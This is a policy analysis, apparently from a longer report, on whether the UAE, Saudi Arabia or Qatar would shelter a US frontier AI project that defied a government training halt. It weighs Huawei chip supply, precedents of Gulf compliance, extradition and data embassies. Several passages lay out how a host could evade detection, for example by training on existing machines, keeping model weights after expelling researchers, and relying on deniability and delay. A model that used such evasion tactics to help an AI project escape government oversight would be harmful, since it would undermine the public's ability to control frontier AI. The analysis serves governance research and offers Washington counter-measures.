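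Huawei also makes too few chips. Epoch estimates that it will produce 1.5 million this year, which together will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Half will be a version with slower memory, designed for reading users' prompts. About 320,000 will be 950DTs, and The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 of these in one data centre in Inner Mongolia.

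The table shows how many Ascend 950s would match the rated speed of the Nvidia chips a Gulf state might lose. Each figure is the number of Nvidia chips multiplied by 6.75, based on the assumption that they are all about as fast as a B300.

| What the host would replace | Nvidia chips | Ascend 950s needed | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for a 100-day run at the Sanders–Casar limit | 1,160 | 7,800 | 0.5% |
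| Humain's October plan | 27,000 | 182,000 | 12% |
| The amount approved for G42 in 2025 | 35,000 | 236,000 | 16% |
| Qai's allowance through 2028 | 100,000 | 675,000 | 45% |
| Qatar's whole allowance through 2028 | 300,000 | 2.0 million | 135% |

Huawei's software probably wastes more of each chip's speed than assumed here, so the true numbers are probably higher. Even so, China could easily supply enough chips for a small run. At the $20,000 per chip that Epoch assumes, 7,800 chips would cost about $156 million. Huawei has since raised the 950DT's price by 60%, but any of the three states could still afford them.

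Replacing a national AI company's chip supply would be much harder. If Beijing let a Gulf state have 2% of Huawei's output, or 30,000 chips a year, those chips would be equivalent to about 4,400 B300s. That would replace an eighth of the 35,000 chips Washington approved for G42, and a much smaller share of what the UAE plans to buy.

Even 2% may be optimistic, because Huawei cannot meet demand in China. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that the company had no plan to expand abroad "in a fully-fledged way", though it sends limited volumes to some countries where demand is strong, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*, a Reuters report in French, says he expects many Chinese developers to begin training on the 950DT next year. The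 November rule on remote access will push them further towards Huawei's chips by limiting their use of Nvidia chips abroad, so Riyadh would be competing with Chinese laboratories for any Ascend chips it received.

An earlier comparison also suggests that China would have few chips to spare. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a study for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calculates that the 35,000 GB300s approved for the UAE have as much computing power as half of Huawei's entire 2025 output, even if Huawei made 800,000 chips. He seems to count two processors in each GB300. If he counted only one, the share would be about a fifth, based on his estimate that Nvidia's best chip is five times as powerful as Huawei's, which would still be a lot for one small country. Writing in December 2025, he knew of no large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran.

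The performance gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips is likely to widen. Huawei has brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to early 2027 and expects it to be twice as fast as the 950DT. But Nvidia's chips are improving faster, and Epoch expects Nvidia's lead per chip to reach about 17.5 times next year.

Chinese chips could also bring further American penalties. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. A host that had already lost its supply of American chips might ignore this warning, but one that still hoped to keep Microsoft and OpenAI as tenants could not.

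### Beijing's price and its protection

China would want something in return for scarce chips, most obviously the fleeing project's own model, which might be better than anything Chinese laboratories had. The researchers might refuse to hand it over, particularly if they had left America because they feared that a halt would let China take the lead. Accepting Chinese chips would also weaken the host's best argument in Washington, that a frontier project in Abu Dhabi is better for the United States than one in Beijing.

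The host would still depend on a foreign power if it turned to China. *Trump's AI thaw*, an analysis by the European Council on Foreign Relations, points out that China can also deny other countries access to important technology. It recommends that Gulf states work more closely with Europe to reduce their exposure to both the US and China. European partners could offer sites, money and engineers, but they too buy their advanced chips from Nvidia, so they could not replace an American supply.

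China would be an even poorer substitute for American military protection. It has sold drones and other weapons to Gulf states, but it has no defence treaty with any of them, and its only acknowledged military base near the region is in Djibouti, across the Red Sea. It also buys most of Iran's exported oil, which gives it strong reasons not to side with the Gulf states against Tehran. Israel, France and Australia openly reinforced the UAE's defences during the 2026 war. China did not, and it is unclear what it offered in private. If Washington withheld interceptors this winter, Chinese air defences would take months to deliver and longer to connect to the Gulf states' radars and launchers, which are mostly American.

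China could be more useful as a mediator. It hosted the 2023 talks at which Saudi Arabia and Iran agreed to restore relations, and Iran has reason to listen to its largest customer. But that agreement did not stop Iran from attacking Saudi Arabia three years later.

### Does lock-in protect the host?

Soliman thinks American technology companies and the Gulf states are now too closely tied for Washington to reverse course on AI cooperation. Shortly before the November elections, he told EnterpriseAM that a Democratic House might change the political conversation, but that he found a complete reversal hard to imagine. He told Hancock that Nvidia's contracts with G42 and Humain rest on agreements between governments and would survive a change of chief executive.

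June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, stresses that Washington could easily take away access to chips. She told EnterpriseAM that Saudi Arabia's permission to buy them "may be ephemeral", because the US can revoke a licence for a particular product or user. The UAE's status is firmer, but whether G42 must become American is unsettled, and she expects it to stay that way only while Washington sees "commercial interest without evidence of risk". A halted frontier model running in one of G42's data centres would be evidence of risk.

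The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Soliman was talking about ordinary politics, in which the Gulf states keep their promises and Congress complains about the president's business deals. His argument gives good reason to expect chips to keep flowing to the Gulf under those conditions, but it is a much weaker guide to what would happen if a Gulf government helped a company's staff defy an American order.

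Lock-in also has two opposite effects on a ruler's decision. It makes American punishment less likely, because the punishment would hurt American companies too. But it makes the punishment worse for the host if it comes, because the host has more to lose. Suppose a ruler values a fleeing project at *G*, thinks that Washington will carry out its threat with probability *p*, and would lose *L* if it did. Leaving aside his other concerns, he should shelter the project only if

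*G* > *p* × *L*

Suppose the chance of punishment is 60% and the loss would be $20 billion, for an expected loss of $12 billion. Ten years of building might cut the chance to 30% but raise the possible loss to $60 billion, for an expected loss of $18 billion. The ruler would then have more reason to refuse the project, even though punishment would be half as likely. Lock-in makes shelter more attractive only if it reduces the chance of punishment by a larger factor than it increases the loss.

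It probably does not do so at present, because the losses would be very unequal. Stargate UAE is to cost about $30 billion, around 5% of the UAE's annual output and about 0.1% of America's. The Gulf partner also has fewer alternatives. Nvidia could sell its chips to someone else, and Microsoft could build in another country, but G42 could not replace Nvidia.

Washington can also avoid most of the lock-in by cutting off G42 but sparing its American tenants. The tenants therefore do little to protect the machines G42 runs for itself, which a fleeing project would use. Humain's own data centres have little protection either, since few American companies would suffer if Washington cut off supplies to those centres.

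A ruler might still overestimate his protection. He hears from American executives who want his business and from a president who praises him, and he has seen Washington loosen its rules even as Congress complained. But in November Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, urged Congress to pass several bills tightening control over chips. Washington could make this misjudgment less likely by telling the three governments privately, before any halt, which penalties it would impose on a host and that it would exempt American tenants from them.

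## How Gulf states have acted when made to choose

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have all had to choose between an American demand and something else they wanted, such as Chinese technology, Russian money or a higher oil price. Gulf rulers have heeded some private American warnings, but none has had to decide about a halted AI laboratory. Most of the well-documented cases involve the UAE, so past conduct is a better guide to Abu Dhabi than to Riyadh or Doha.

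### G42 gives up its Chinese partners

The closest precedent involves G42, the company most likely to host a fleeing project. In 2023 G42 was using Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. That year it held talks with the US Bureau of Industry and Security. According to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft invests US$1.5 billion in UAE’s G42 in pivot from China*, the two sides reached an understanding that G42 would reduce its presence in China or face possible penalties. A leading member of Congress was also calling for sanctions.

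The New York Times described G42's Chinese ties in November 2023. Within weeks, the company announced it was cutting them (Lim 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*). In February 2024 it said it had sold its Chinese holdings, and in April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. Washington later let Microsoft send advanced chips to a Microsoft site in the UAE, according to GZERO Media's *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE*.

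Washington had asked one company, G42, to change its suppliers and sell some shares. G42's compliance was unsurprising, since the penalty and the reward were both fairly clear and it was exchanging Chinese technology for better American technology.

Abu Dhabi may not have given up as much as G42 did. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Lunate, another investment firm in Tahnoon's network, had taken over management of G42's China-focused fund. Washington also had reason to doubt G42's word. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Middle East Eye, US intelligence learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, notes that the report is unconfirmed. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024) asked for an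 official intelligence assessment before the Microsoft deal went any further.

The full reward took a long time to arrive. AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*, an analysis from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, describes months of delay in the chip deals announced in May 2025. The first reported licences, in October, were for American customers in the UAE. G42 received permission for its own large purchase in November 2025, about two years after it had begun to drop its Chinese suppliers. The UAE's willingness to wait suggests that it values the chips highly. The delay might also make a ruler sceptical of a US offer of future chips in return for giving up a team already at work.

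Saudi Arabia had not faced the same choice by March 2024, as Alexa Parks of the consultancy Eurasia Group pointed out in GZERO Media (2024). Two months later the head of Alat, a Saudi state technology company, said the company would withdraw its investments from China if Washington asked, but he could say this without having to give anything up at the time.

### Huawei's phone network and the F-35

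The UAE refused a much larger reward when accepting it would have meant concessions over its phone network. In the last hours of Trump's first term, it signed a deal to buy up to 50 F-35 fighters. The deal was reportedly an incentive for recognising Israel, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for Congress, *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026). With drones and munitions, the package was worth $23 billion.

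The Biden administration paused the sale to review it, partly because of the UAE's ties to China, and then offered to go ahead on conditions. It wanted Huawei out of the country's 5G network because it thought the company's presence there could endanger the security of American weapons. It also wanted a "clear, mutual understanding of Emirati obligations" before, during and after delivery, according to a State Department spokesperson quoted by KEYT.

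The UAE suspended the talks on 14 December 2021, according to PBS's *U.A.E. will 'suspend discussions' on $23 billion weapons deal with U.S* (2021). An Emirati official blamed technical requirements, "sovereign operational restrictions" and a cost-benefit analysis, in a statement carried by Ynet's *UAE told the U.S. it will suspend talks on F-35 jets*. Emirati officials reportedly also complained about the demand to limit Huawei's role, according to The Soufan Center (2021), a security research group. Some analysts thought tension over China was largely responsible, Hussain reports in *Was there a China factor in UAE’s scuttling of F-35 jet deal*. The following month the UAE was still working with Huawei on 5G, according to C4ISRNET's *F-35 fighters, 5G networks, and how the UAE is trying to balance*.

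Here the reward was specific and valuable, but the demand was broad. The UAE would have had to replace Huawei equipment across a national network and let Washington restrict how it used its own aircraft for decades. It also had an alternative supplier, whereas G42 had none comparable to Nvidia. Eleven days before it suspended the talks, the UAE had ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France for about €14 billion. The Rafale is a modern fighter, though less stealthy than the F-35, and France did not ask the UAE to remove Huawei equipment.

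The UAE lost little beyond the aircraft by refusing. President Biden named it a Major Defense Partner less than three years later, and Washington is not known to have made changes to the phone network a condition of G42 getting chips. The two governments have discussed the F-35 on and off since 2021 without reaching agreement. In September 2026 the Trump administration proposed selling 48 of them to Saudi Arabia, and the Congressional Research Service thinks this may revive Emirati interest.

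### The building site at Khalifa port

In 2021 Washington asked the UAE to stop work on a building site at Khalifa, a commercial port about 50 miles from the city of Abu Dhabi. The Chinese state company Cosco runs a terminal there. US intelligence agencies had learned that spring that China was secretly building what they suspected was a military facility at the port, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Daily Alert. CNN (2021) adds that the agencies had seen ships disguised as commercial vessels enter the port, and that these looked like a type the Chinese military uses to intercept signals.

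The Biden administration warned that a Chinese military presence could threaten relations, and American officials visited several times. By November, construction had stopped. Middle East Eye's *UAE halts construction at Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi* reports that in December Anwar Gargash, a diplomatic adviser to the president, confirmed that the UAE had ordered the halt after hearing the American arguments. The Emirati government has always denied planning to host a Chinese base, and according to the Journal, the government appeared not to know what the building was for.

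US intelligence agencies detected suspicious construction at the port again in December 2022, according to leaked US documents. Some analysts told Hussain, however, that Washington tends to misjudge China's role in the region. In late 2025, two former US officials told Middle East Eye that Chinese military personnel had been at a different base in Abu Dhabi and that the UAE had denied Americans access to part of it. Both spoke anonymously, and no public evidence supports their account. If their account is true, the UAE gave up the site Washington had found and continued its relationship with China somewhere less visible.

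Cinzia Bianco of the European Council on Foreign Relations concludes from this record that the "Emiratis feel they can withstand any US pressure," as quoted in Middle East Eye's *How the UAE keeps the US close while hedging against it*. But the Emiratis did stop building at Khalifa within months.

### Telegram and Binance

Dubai has already sheltered a technology company whose founder had fallen out with his government. Pavel Durov left Russia in 2014 after refusing to give the security services data on users of his social network VKontakte. He tried several cities before moving the team behind Telegram, his messaging app, to Dubai in 2017. Russia is not known to have punished the UAE for taking him in.

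An American order then stopped one of Telegram's projects. The company had raised $1.7 billion to launch a digital currency, and in October 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, sued in New York. In March 2020 the judge barred Telegram from delivering the currency to its investors, including those outside the United States. Telegram gave up two months later, and agreed to return $1.2 billion and pay an $18.5 million penalty. Durov explained that Washington could use its control of the dollar, and of Apple's and Google's app stores, against a company that defied it. The UAE does not seem to have intervened on either side.

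The order against Telegram is the nearest thing to a US halt order against a technology company in the Gulf, and it worked without help from the local government. But Telegram needed American investors and app stores, which a team with an Emirati patron, its own chips and no customers would not need.

The UAE was later unable to protect Durov outside the country. He had been a UAE citizen since 2021, but French police arrested him at an airport near Paris in August 2024 over crimes by Telegram users. The UAE asked for consular access, but he could not return to Dubai until March 2025, when a French judge let him travel. Researchers who defied a US halt would face a similar risk of arrest each time they flew abroad.

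Changpeng Zhao, the founder of Binance, was living in the UAE while the US Justice Department investigated the company for breaking sanctions and anti-money-laundering rules. In November 2023 he flew to Seattle and pleaded guilty, and Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Prosecutors then asked the court to keep him in the United States until his sentencing, partly because the country had no extradition treaty with the UAE. He served four months in prison.

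Zhao could have stayed in Dubai, and the UAE is not known to have pressed him to leave. He went because Binance could not have kept its banks and many of its customers while fighting the US government. Abu Dhabi had given the company some early approvals, but it made its large commitments after the plea. MGX invested $2 billion in Binance in March 2025, and Abu Dhabi's financial zone granted the company full licences that December, weeks after Trump pardoned Zhao.

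### Russian money before and after a clear threat

The UAE did not join Western sanctions after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russians bought homes in Dubai and moved companies there. US Treasury officials visited to ask for tighter controls, but at first they threatened no specific penalty. In June 2022 an American judge authorised the seizure of a Boeing 787 belonging to the Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich, which was thought to be in Dubai. The UAE is not known to have handed it over.

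The response changed when Washington threatened particular banks. The UAE's central bank had licensed a Russian lender, MTS Bank, in Abu Dhabi, but it cancelled the licence about five weeks after the United States and Britain sanctioned MTS in February 2023. On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order under which any foreign bank that handled payments for Russia's war industry could lose its accounts in the United States. Reuters reported that by March 2024 First Abu Dhabi Bank and Dubai Islamic Bank had suspended several accounts linked to Russian trade.

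This is some of the best evidence on what makes the UAE comply, because it faced much the same request before and after the threat became specific, and was still interested in Russian business. Even then, it complied only where the threat applied. Russian oligarchs still keep money in Dubai property, according to Mint's *Fugitive criminals need a new hideout since the UAE started extraditing them*.

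The UAE's trade with Iran survived American pressure for much longer. In 2024 the UAE still supplied about a third of Iran's imports, and Iranian companies had long used Dubai to get around sanctions. The UAE suspended all trade and financial transactions with Iran only in August 2026, after months of Iranian attacks and reportedly at Washington's request. Within weeks Emirati officials were again talking about the need for an understanding with Tehran. The Congressional Research Service calls Emirati enforcement of sanctions "notoriously uneven", partly because the authorities lack capacity and partly because they choose not to act.

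### Could Washington get the researchers back?

The United States has no extradition treaty with any of the three states. The official list of such treaties in the U.S. Code (2015) has no entry for the UAE, and the two countries are not known to have signed one since.

The United States and the UAE signed a mutual legal assistance treaty in February 2022, the first US treaty of this kind with a country on the Arabian Peninsula, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States and United Arab Emirates Sign Bilateral Agreement*. Such a treaty helps prosecutors gather evidence abroad. The U.S. Senate's *Treaty with the United Arab Emirates on Mutual Legal Assistance* (2025) lists taking testimony, conducting searches, tracing people and freezing assets among the help it covers. American prosecutors could use the treaty to ask for a data centre's records, or perhaps for a copy of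 a stolen model. They could not use it to bring a researcher home for trial, although it would allow a prisoner to be transferred temporarily to give evidence.

The treaty also seems not to be in force. President Biden sent it to the Senate on 14 January 2025, in his last week in office. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties* page showed no further action as of August 2026, and there is no known Senate approval since then.

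The lack of an extradition treaty would not protect a foreigner whom the ruler no longer wanted, because the state could cancel his residence permit and expel him without a judge's approval. In June 2020 Dubai police arrested Ramon Abbas, a Nigerian fraudster known online as Hushpuppi, whom the FBI was investigating. The UAE expelled him, and he was in American custody in Chicago about three weeks later.

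The UAE's constitution forbids the extradition of citizens and political refugees, so a ruler who wanted to keep the researchers could make them citizens. Foreigners in selected professions have had a route to citizenship since 2021. An Emirati court might also refuse an extradition request if the alleged offence was not a crime in the UAE. Defying an American halt would not be a crime there, but stealing a company's trade secrets probably would be. Researchers who had copied their employer's model weights would therefore have a weaker defence against extradition than colleagues who had brought only their knowledge.

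How the UAE treats other countries' requests depends a good deal on who is asking. South Africa had an extradition treaty with the UAE when it sought the Gupta brothers' extradition over alleged corruption. A Dubai court rejected the request on 13 February 2023, eight months after the brothers' arrest, but South Africa's justice minister said his government did not learn of this until April, according to DW's *Gupta brothers* (2023).

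The UAE gave a technical reason for not extraditing the Gupta brothers to South Africa. The National's *Dubai court rejects extradition request for Gupta brothers over documentation* (2023) quotes the justice ministry as saying that South Africa had sent cancelled arrest warrants for the fraud charge and no warrant for the corruption charge. The ministry invited South Africa to apply again with new papers. The mistake may have been real, but the UAE had held several meetings with the South Africans about the file, and a government that wanted to hand the brothers over could have asked for the right documents before the court ruled. US sanctions imposed on the family in 2019 had not stopped the brothers from living in Dubai.

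European governments have recently had more success. In August the UAE sent Daniel Kinahan, an alleged Irish drug boss, back to Dublin, as The National's *UAE hands over alleged drug kingpin Daniel Kinahan to Irish authorities* (2026) reports. He had lived in Dubai for a decade. In 2022 the US offered up to $5 million for information leading to his capture. The UAE handed him over more than four years after that offer, but less than four months after Ireland issued a warrant and the UAE arrested him. A new treaty with Ireland had taken effect the year before.

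Over the past two years the UAE has also extradited at least 28 people to France and 23 to Belgium. Ata's *UAE issued 173 extradition decisions in money laundering and terrorism cases* gives the official total for 2025. Mint links these handovers to the UAE's removal from the money-laundering grey list and to other diplomatic gains. Radha Stirling, who runs the legal-aid group Detained in Dubai, points out that the UAE agreed to send the trader Sanjay Shah to Denmark months after Denmark lifted a ban on arms sales to the UAE. The Danish foreign ministry did not directly address the suggestion that one was traded for the other.

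Andreas Krieg, a Gulf specialist at King's College London, calls the extraditions "a drop in the bucket". He says rebel commanders and sanctions evaders from around the world still live in Dubai because their presence gives the UAE influence. Frontier AI researchers would be more like those residents than like Kinahan, since the state would have invited them for their skills.

Saudi Arabia has protected some of its own citizens from American courts. In 2017 Abdulrahman Noorah, a Saudi student charged with killing a teenager in a hit-and-run in Oregon, cut off his tracking bracelet and reappeared in the kingdom. American investigators believe Saudi officials helped him escape. The kingdom has not returned him. But Gulf governments have a duty to their own students, so the case is weak evidence of what they would do for American engineers.

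### The oil cut that brought no consequences

Saudi Arabia's clearest recent defiance of Washington was over oil. President Biden visited the crown prince in July 2022, hoping for more oil production. On 5 October, OPEC+, a group of oil exporters that includes Saudi Arabia and Russia, agreed to cut its production target by two million barrels a day. The Saudi foreign ministry later said the Americans had asked for a month's delay, which would have put the decision after the November congressional elections.

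Biden said on television that there would be "consequences", and senior Democrats called for a freeze on arms sales. No significant penalty is known to have followed. In November his administration told an American court that the crown prince was immune from a lawsuit over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Saudi Arabia cut oil production again in 2023, and in August 2024 the United States lifted its ban on selling the kingdom offensive weapons.

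The cut did less harm than Washington had feared. Many producers were already pumping below their targets, so the actual reduction was closer to one million barrels a day, and oil was cheaper by early December than on the day of the decision. Biden had little reason to start a damaging quarrel over a problem that was going away. A ruler could conclude from this that American anger passes, but an AI model that kept training despite a US halt would give Biden's successor a stronger reason to act.

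### Qatar's guests

Qatar has sheltered two of Washington's enemies with Washington's agreement. The Taliban opened an office in Doha in June 2013 so that American officials could talk to them about ending the war in Afghanistan. The Taliban put up the flag and nameplate of their former government, which made the office look like an embassy. The Afghan president objected, the Americans complained, and Qatar had the nameplate removed within days. Talks at the office later led to the US–Taliban agreement of 2020.

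Qatar also accepted conditions on individuals it hosted. In 2014 the United States released five Taliban prisoners from Guantánamo Bay in exchange for a captured American soldier. Qatar took the five in and agreed to stop them leaving the country for a year, then kept the restrictions in place after the year ended.

Hamas has had a political office in Doha since 2012, and Qatar says it opened the office at Washington's request, as a channel for indirect talks. Qatar used that channel to help free hostages after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. In November 2024, after Hamas had rejected another hostage proposal, American officials said they had told Qatar that Hamas's presence was no longer acceptable. Qatar suspended its mediation, and the Hamas negotiators left Doha for a time. But Qatar said it had not closed the office permanently, and in January 2025 it helped broker a ceasefire.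 Hamas leaders were meeting in Doha when Israel bombed them in September 2025.

These arrangements worked because Washington wanted an intermediary to talk to Qatar's guests, and Qatar could point to American consent whenever Congress complained. Hosting a halted AI project would serve no such purpose unless Washington decided it would rather have the team under supervision in Doha than in Beijing. Qatar's leaders have built much of their security on being useful to the United States, and their record gives little reason to think they would take the risk without American consent.

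### When pressure has worked

The table compares the main cases. Where another government or a court made the demand, the second column says so.

| Case | Demand | Threat or reward | Response | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42's Chinese ties | Drop Chinese suppliers and investments | Penalties; access to American technology | Complied, though another Abu Dhabi firm reportedly took over the fund | Months | Microsoft's investment in 2024; large chip approval in 2025 |
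| Huawei and the F-35 | Remove Huawei from 5G; accept limits on the jets | F-35s | Refused | 11 months after signing | No F-35s, but closer defence ties |
| Khalifa port | Stop construction | Unspecified damage to relations | Stopped the work | About six months | New US suspicions from December 2022 |
| Telegram's currency | US court: do not issue it | Court penalties; loss of app stores and dollars | Company complied; UAE stayed out | Seven months from lawsuit to surrender | Telegram stayed in Dubai |
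| Binance | US prosecutors: answer criminal charges | Loss of banks and customers | Founder went to the US himself | Years of investigation | Pardon; full Abu Dhabi licences |
| Russian money, 2022 | Tighten controls | Nothing specific | Mostly resisted | Not applicable | More Russian money arrived |
| Russian payments, 2023–24 | Stop serving a sanctioned bank and the war industry | Loss of US accounts | Central bank and commercial banks acted | Five weeks to three months | Property largely untouched |
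| Gupta brothers | South Africa: extradite | None known | Arrested, then refused | Eight months | Invitation to reapply |
| Daniel Kinahan | Ireland: extradite | Better relations with Europe | Handed over | Four months after arrest | More fugitives left Dubai |
| Saudi-led oil cut | Wait a month | Unspecified "consequences" | Refused | None | No known penalty |
| Hamas office | Remove Hamas, after years of consent | Unspecified | Negotiators left for a time | Days or weeks | Qatar resumed mediation |

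In these cases, Gulf states have tended to give way when Washington made a narrow demand and tied it to something they could not get elsewhere, and to resist when the demand was broad or the penalty vague. G42 and the Russian payments fit this pattern best. The oil cut also fits, since Washington had named no penalty beforehand.

Khalifa port is an awkward case, because the UAE stopped the work even though the only threat was that relations might suffer. The most likely reason is that it had to give up little. If the Emirati government did not know what China was building, it had nothing to defend, and it could keep the commercial port. The same reason could explain much of the G42 case. The F-35 refusal supports this explanation, because the reward there was large and the UAE still thought it would have to give up too much.

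Both the cost of complying and the clarity of the penalty seem to matter. Dubai's banks changed their behaviour only after Biden's December 2023 order, though Russian business had been worth about as much to them just before it.

The evidence is too thin to support a firm rule. Most of the cases come from one country, and several involve companies or banks that made their own decisions. Newspapers are also more likely to learn of a quarrel than of a demand that a ruler accepted in private, so Gulf states may comply more often than these cases suggest. And once a threat is known to have failed, it is easy to judge that it was vague.

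Washington has also tolerated some conduct it strongly disliked. UN monitors and press reports have implicated the UAE in arming the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese militia that the State Department says has committed genocide. The UAE denies arming the group. The United States has sanctioned several UAE-based companies over the war but, according to the Congressional Research Service, US officials have avoided publicly accusing the Emirati government. Deniability seems to have helped the UAE, and it might help again if a halted team worked under a local university's name.

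### Why a frontier AI project is a harder case

A training run would be harder to detect than the excavation at Khalifa port, which satellites could photograph, or the choice of a phone network supplier, which anyone can find out. It happens inside an existing building, on machines that may already be doing lawful work. But if thirty well-known researchers left San Francisco within a month of a halt, their former employer and the FBI would know. Washington might therefore learn quickly which country they had gone to, but take much longer to prove what they were doing there.

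The project's value would also make a ruler less willing to give it up. G42 traded inferior partners for better ones, but here Washington would be asking him to surrender what might be the most capable model outside the United States in order to keep buying chips. The chips could seem worth less to him if he could train only second-rate models on them. But Washington would care far more about a halted frontier model than it did about a Russian oligarch's flat, so he should expect a firmer response than the UAE has usually received.

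It would also be hard to tell whether the host had complied. Qatar could send Hamas negotiators out of Doha, and everyone could see they had gone. But a host could send the AI researchers away and keep a copy of the weights, much as Abu Dhabi reportedly kept its Chinese investments after G42 had sold them. Local engineers who had worked with the team could then continue the project. They would be less skilled, but the US would have no Americans among them to prosecute.

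Delay would favour the host, because in most of these cases the UAE took longer to act than a 100-day training run would last. The quicker responses, such as Abbas's expulsion and the closure of MTS Bank, concerned foreigners with no powerful local patron, and the authorities already knew whom to act against. To get a response that quickly, Washington would need to name the people, the data centre and the penalty within the first few weeks. US officials needed months of meetings to stop construction at one site at Khalifa, even though they already knew its location.

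## Forms of shelter and how the sums come out for each state

A Gulf ruler could take in a halted team or turn it away. He could also give the researchers homes but no machines, hire some of them, ask Washington's permission to host them, or refuse them and ask Washington for something in return. These options differ in how much he would gain, how soon Washington would notice, and whether he could plausibly deny what he was doing.

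### Six ways to answer a halted team

Open hosting would be worth the most. The project would keep its name and staff, recruit worldwide and sell its model to anyone still willing to buy. Saudi Arabia already makes a lawful version of this offer. In September its technology minister, Abdullah Al-Swaha, told a forum in Silicon Valley that the kingdom could provide AI companies with computing capacity, capital and customers, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026). His example was Humain's partnership with xAI to run the Grok model in the kingdom. If a halted laboratory signed a similar deal, Washington would know at once and the ruler could not deny it. He would allow such a deal only if he expected Washington to tolerate it, or wanted people to see him refuse an American order.

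The host could do a much smaller favour by letting the researchers live in the country without giving them computing power. They could teach at a university and wait for the halt to end. The US government would soon know where they were, but the host could truthfully say that nobody was training anything. The UAE has housed people wanted by other governments for years with little harm to itself. The immediate benefit would be small, because researchers without machines fall behind. But if the halt collapsed a year later, the researchers would already be in Dubai. The risk would grow if American prosecutors charged them with crimes, because the ruler would then have to decide whether to hand them over.

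Hiring the team into a state company would give the state more of the team's knowledge. The researchers could work on a national model, teach local engineers and perhaps rebuild much of what they left behind. AI companies often hire foreign researchers, so the ruler could say these people had simply changed jobs. That would be harder to believe if thirty of them came from the same halted project, or if the company's next model suddenly matched the best American ones.

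G42 would be a risky employer for them. EnterpriseAM notes that if G42 became an American company to keep its chip access, American investigators with a warrant could demand its data wherever it was stored. Washington would find it harder to monitor Humain. BIS has an export control officer working with the Emirati authorities, but June Park told EnterpriseAM that it was unclear whether Humain had a similar arrangement.

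A government agency could keep the work more secret than any company. BIS's July rule also counts Emirati government agencies as approved entities, so they can import advanced chips without a US licence. Saudi agencies need a licence, but in January the kingdom's data and AI authority launched Hexagon, a planned 480-megawatt government data centre in Riyadh, as Ata reports in *Saudi Arabia to build world’s largest government data centre*. The authority intends it for public services, and it is unclear how much of it will be suitable for training.

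Secrecy would help the ruler only while it lasted. If the programme were exposed, he could hardly disown his own ministry, whereas he could blame a company's managers for an embarrassing project. Washington might assume that a secret state programme built on a halted American model was military. Some researchers would refuse to join, and the programme could not earn money from ordinary customers.

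The ruler could instead ask for Washington's consent. American officials might agree if they thought the team would otherwise go to China, or if they had halted the work because one company had secured its model badly. The team could then continue in Abu Dhabi or Doha under American inspectors, with limits on what it trained. The host would gain skilled people at very little risk, but not sovereign AI, because Washington could stop the work again.

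American laboratories already have ordinary reasons to want sites abroad. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, and describes Saudi Arabia and the UAE as competing for the computing work that moves overseas. But President Trump has threatened to tax foreign data centres. He singled out Google's $15 billion plan for Finland, a NATO ally, according to TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*. Consent would also depend on who had ordered the halt. The president could make an exception to his own order, but probably not to a pause set by Congress in law, unless the law allowed it. If China had joined the halt, it would have to agree too.

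A ruler could also gain by refusing the team, telling Washington about the approach and asking for something he already wanted in return. The UAE might ask BIS to renew G42's chip access beyond April, and Saudi Arabia might ask for a list of approved companies like the Emirati one. Washington would give up little by granting either request. Qatar would probably want a defence promise that the next president could not cancel, which would be much harder to deliver because it would take a treaty.

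G42's break with its Chinese suppliers shows that Abu Dhabi will make trades of this kind, but it waited about two years for the full reward and might want it sooner next time. By rewarding one refusal, Washington might encourage other governments to court American laboratories in order to be rewarded for turning them away. Washington would also need to check that the refusal was real, since a ruler could reject the project in public and hire several of its members a year later.

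### Whose law applies in a data embassy?

Saudi Arabia and the UAE both want to host *data embassies*, which are data centres governed by foreign law (G42 calls them digital embassies). A data embassy under American law would be subject to a US halt even in the Gulf. One under the law of a country that had not ordered a halt would keep the US halt out of the local courts, but would not protect the project from American penalties.

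Estonia created the first data embassy through a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg. It keeps copies of its core government databases there, and Luxembourg's officials cannot enter the site without Estonian approval. Monaco signed a similar agreement in 2021. *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies* (Meenagh, Koroleva and Imam, 2025) explains that these countries needed special agreements because the 1961 Vienna Convention, which protects ordinary embassies, was not thought to cover a separate data centre. A private laboratory cannot obtain this status unless a government makes the agreement.

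Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would extend the idea to companies. The country's Communications, Space and Technology Commission, CST (2025), opened a month-long consultation on the draft on 14 April 2025. The draft defines a hub as a data centre, or a clearly separated part of one, and describes three types. The table draws on summaries by two law firms, Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) and Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. The last column is an inference, since the draft does not mention halt orders.

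| Type of hub | Who uses it | Whose law applies | Effect on a halted American project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, under an agreement with Saudi Arabia | That government's | The project could use it only if a foreign government adopted the work as its own |
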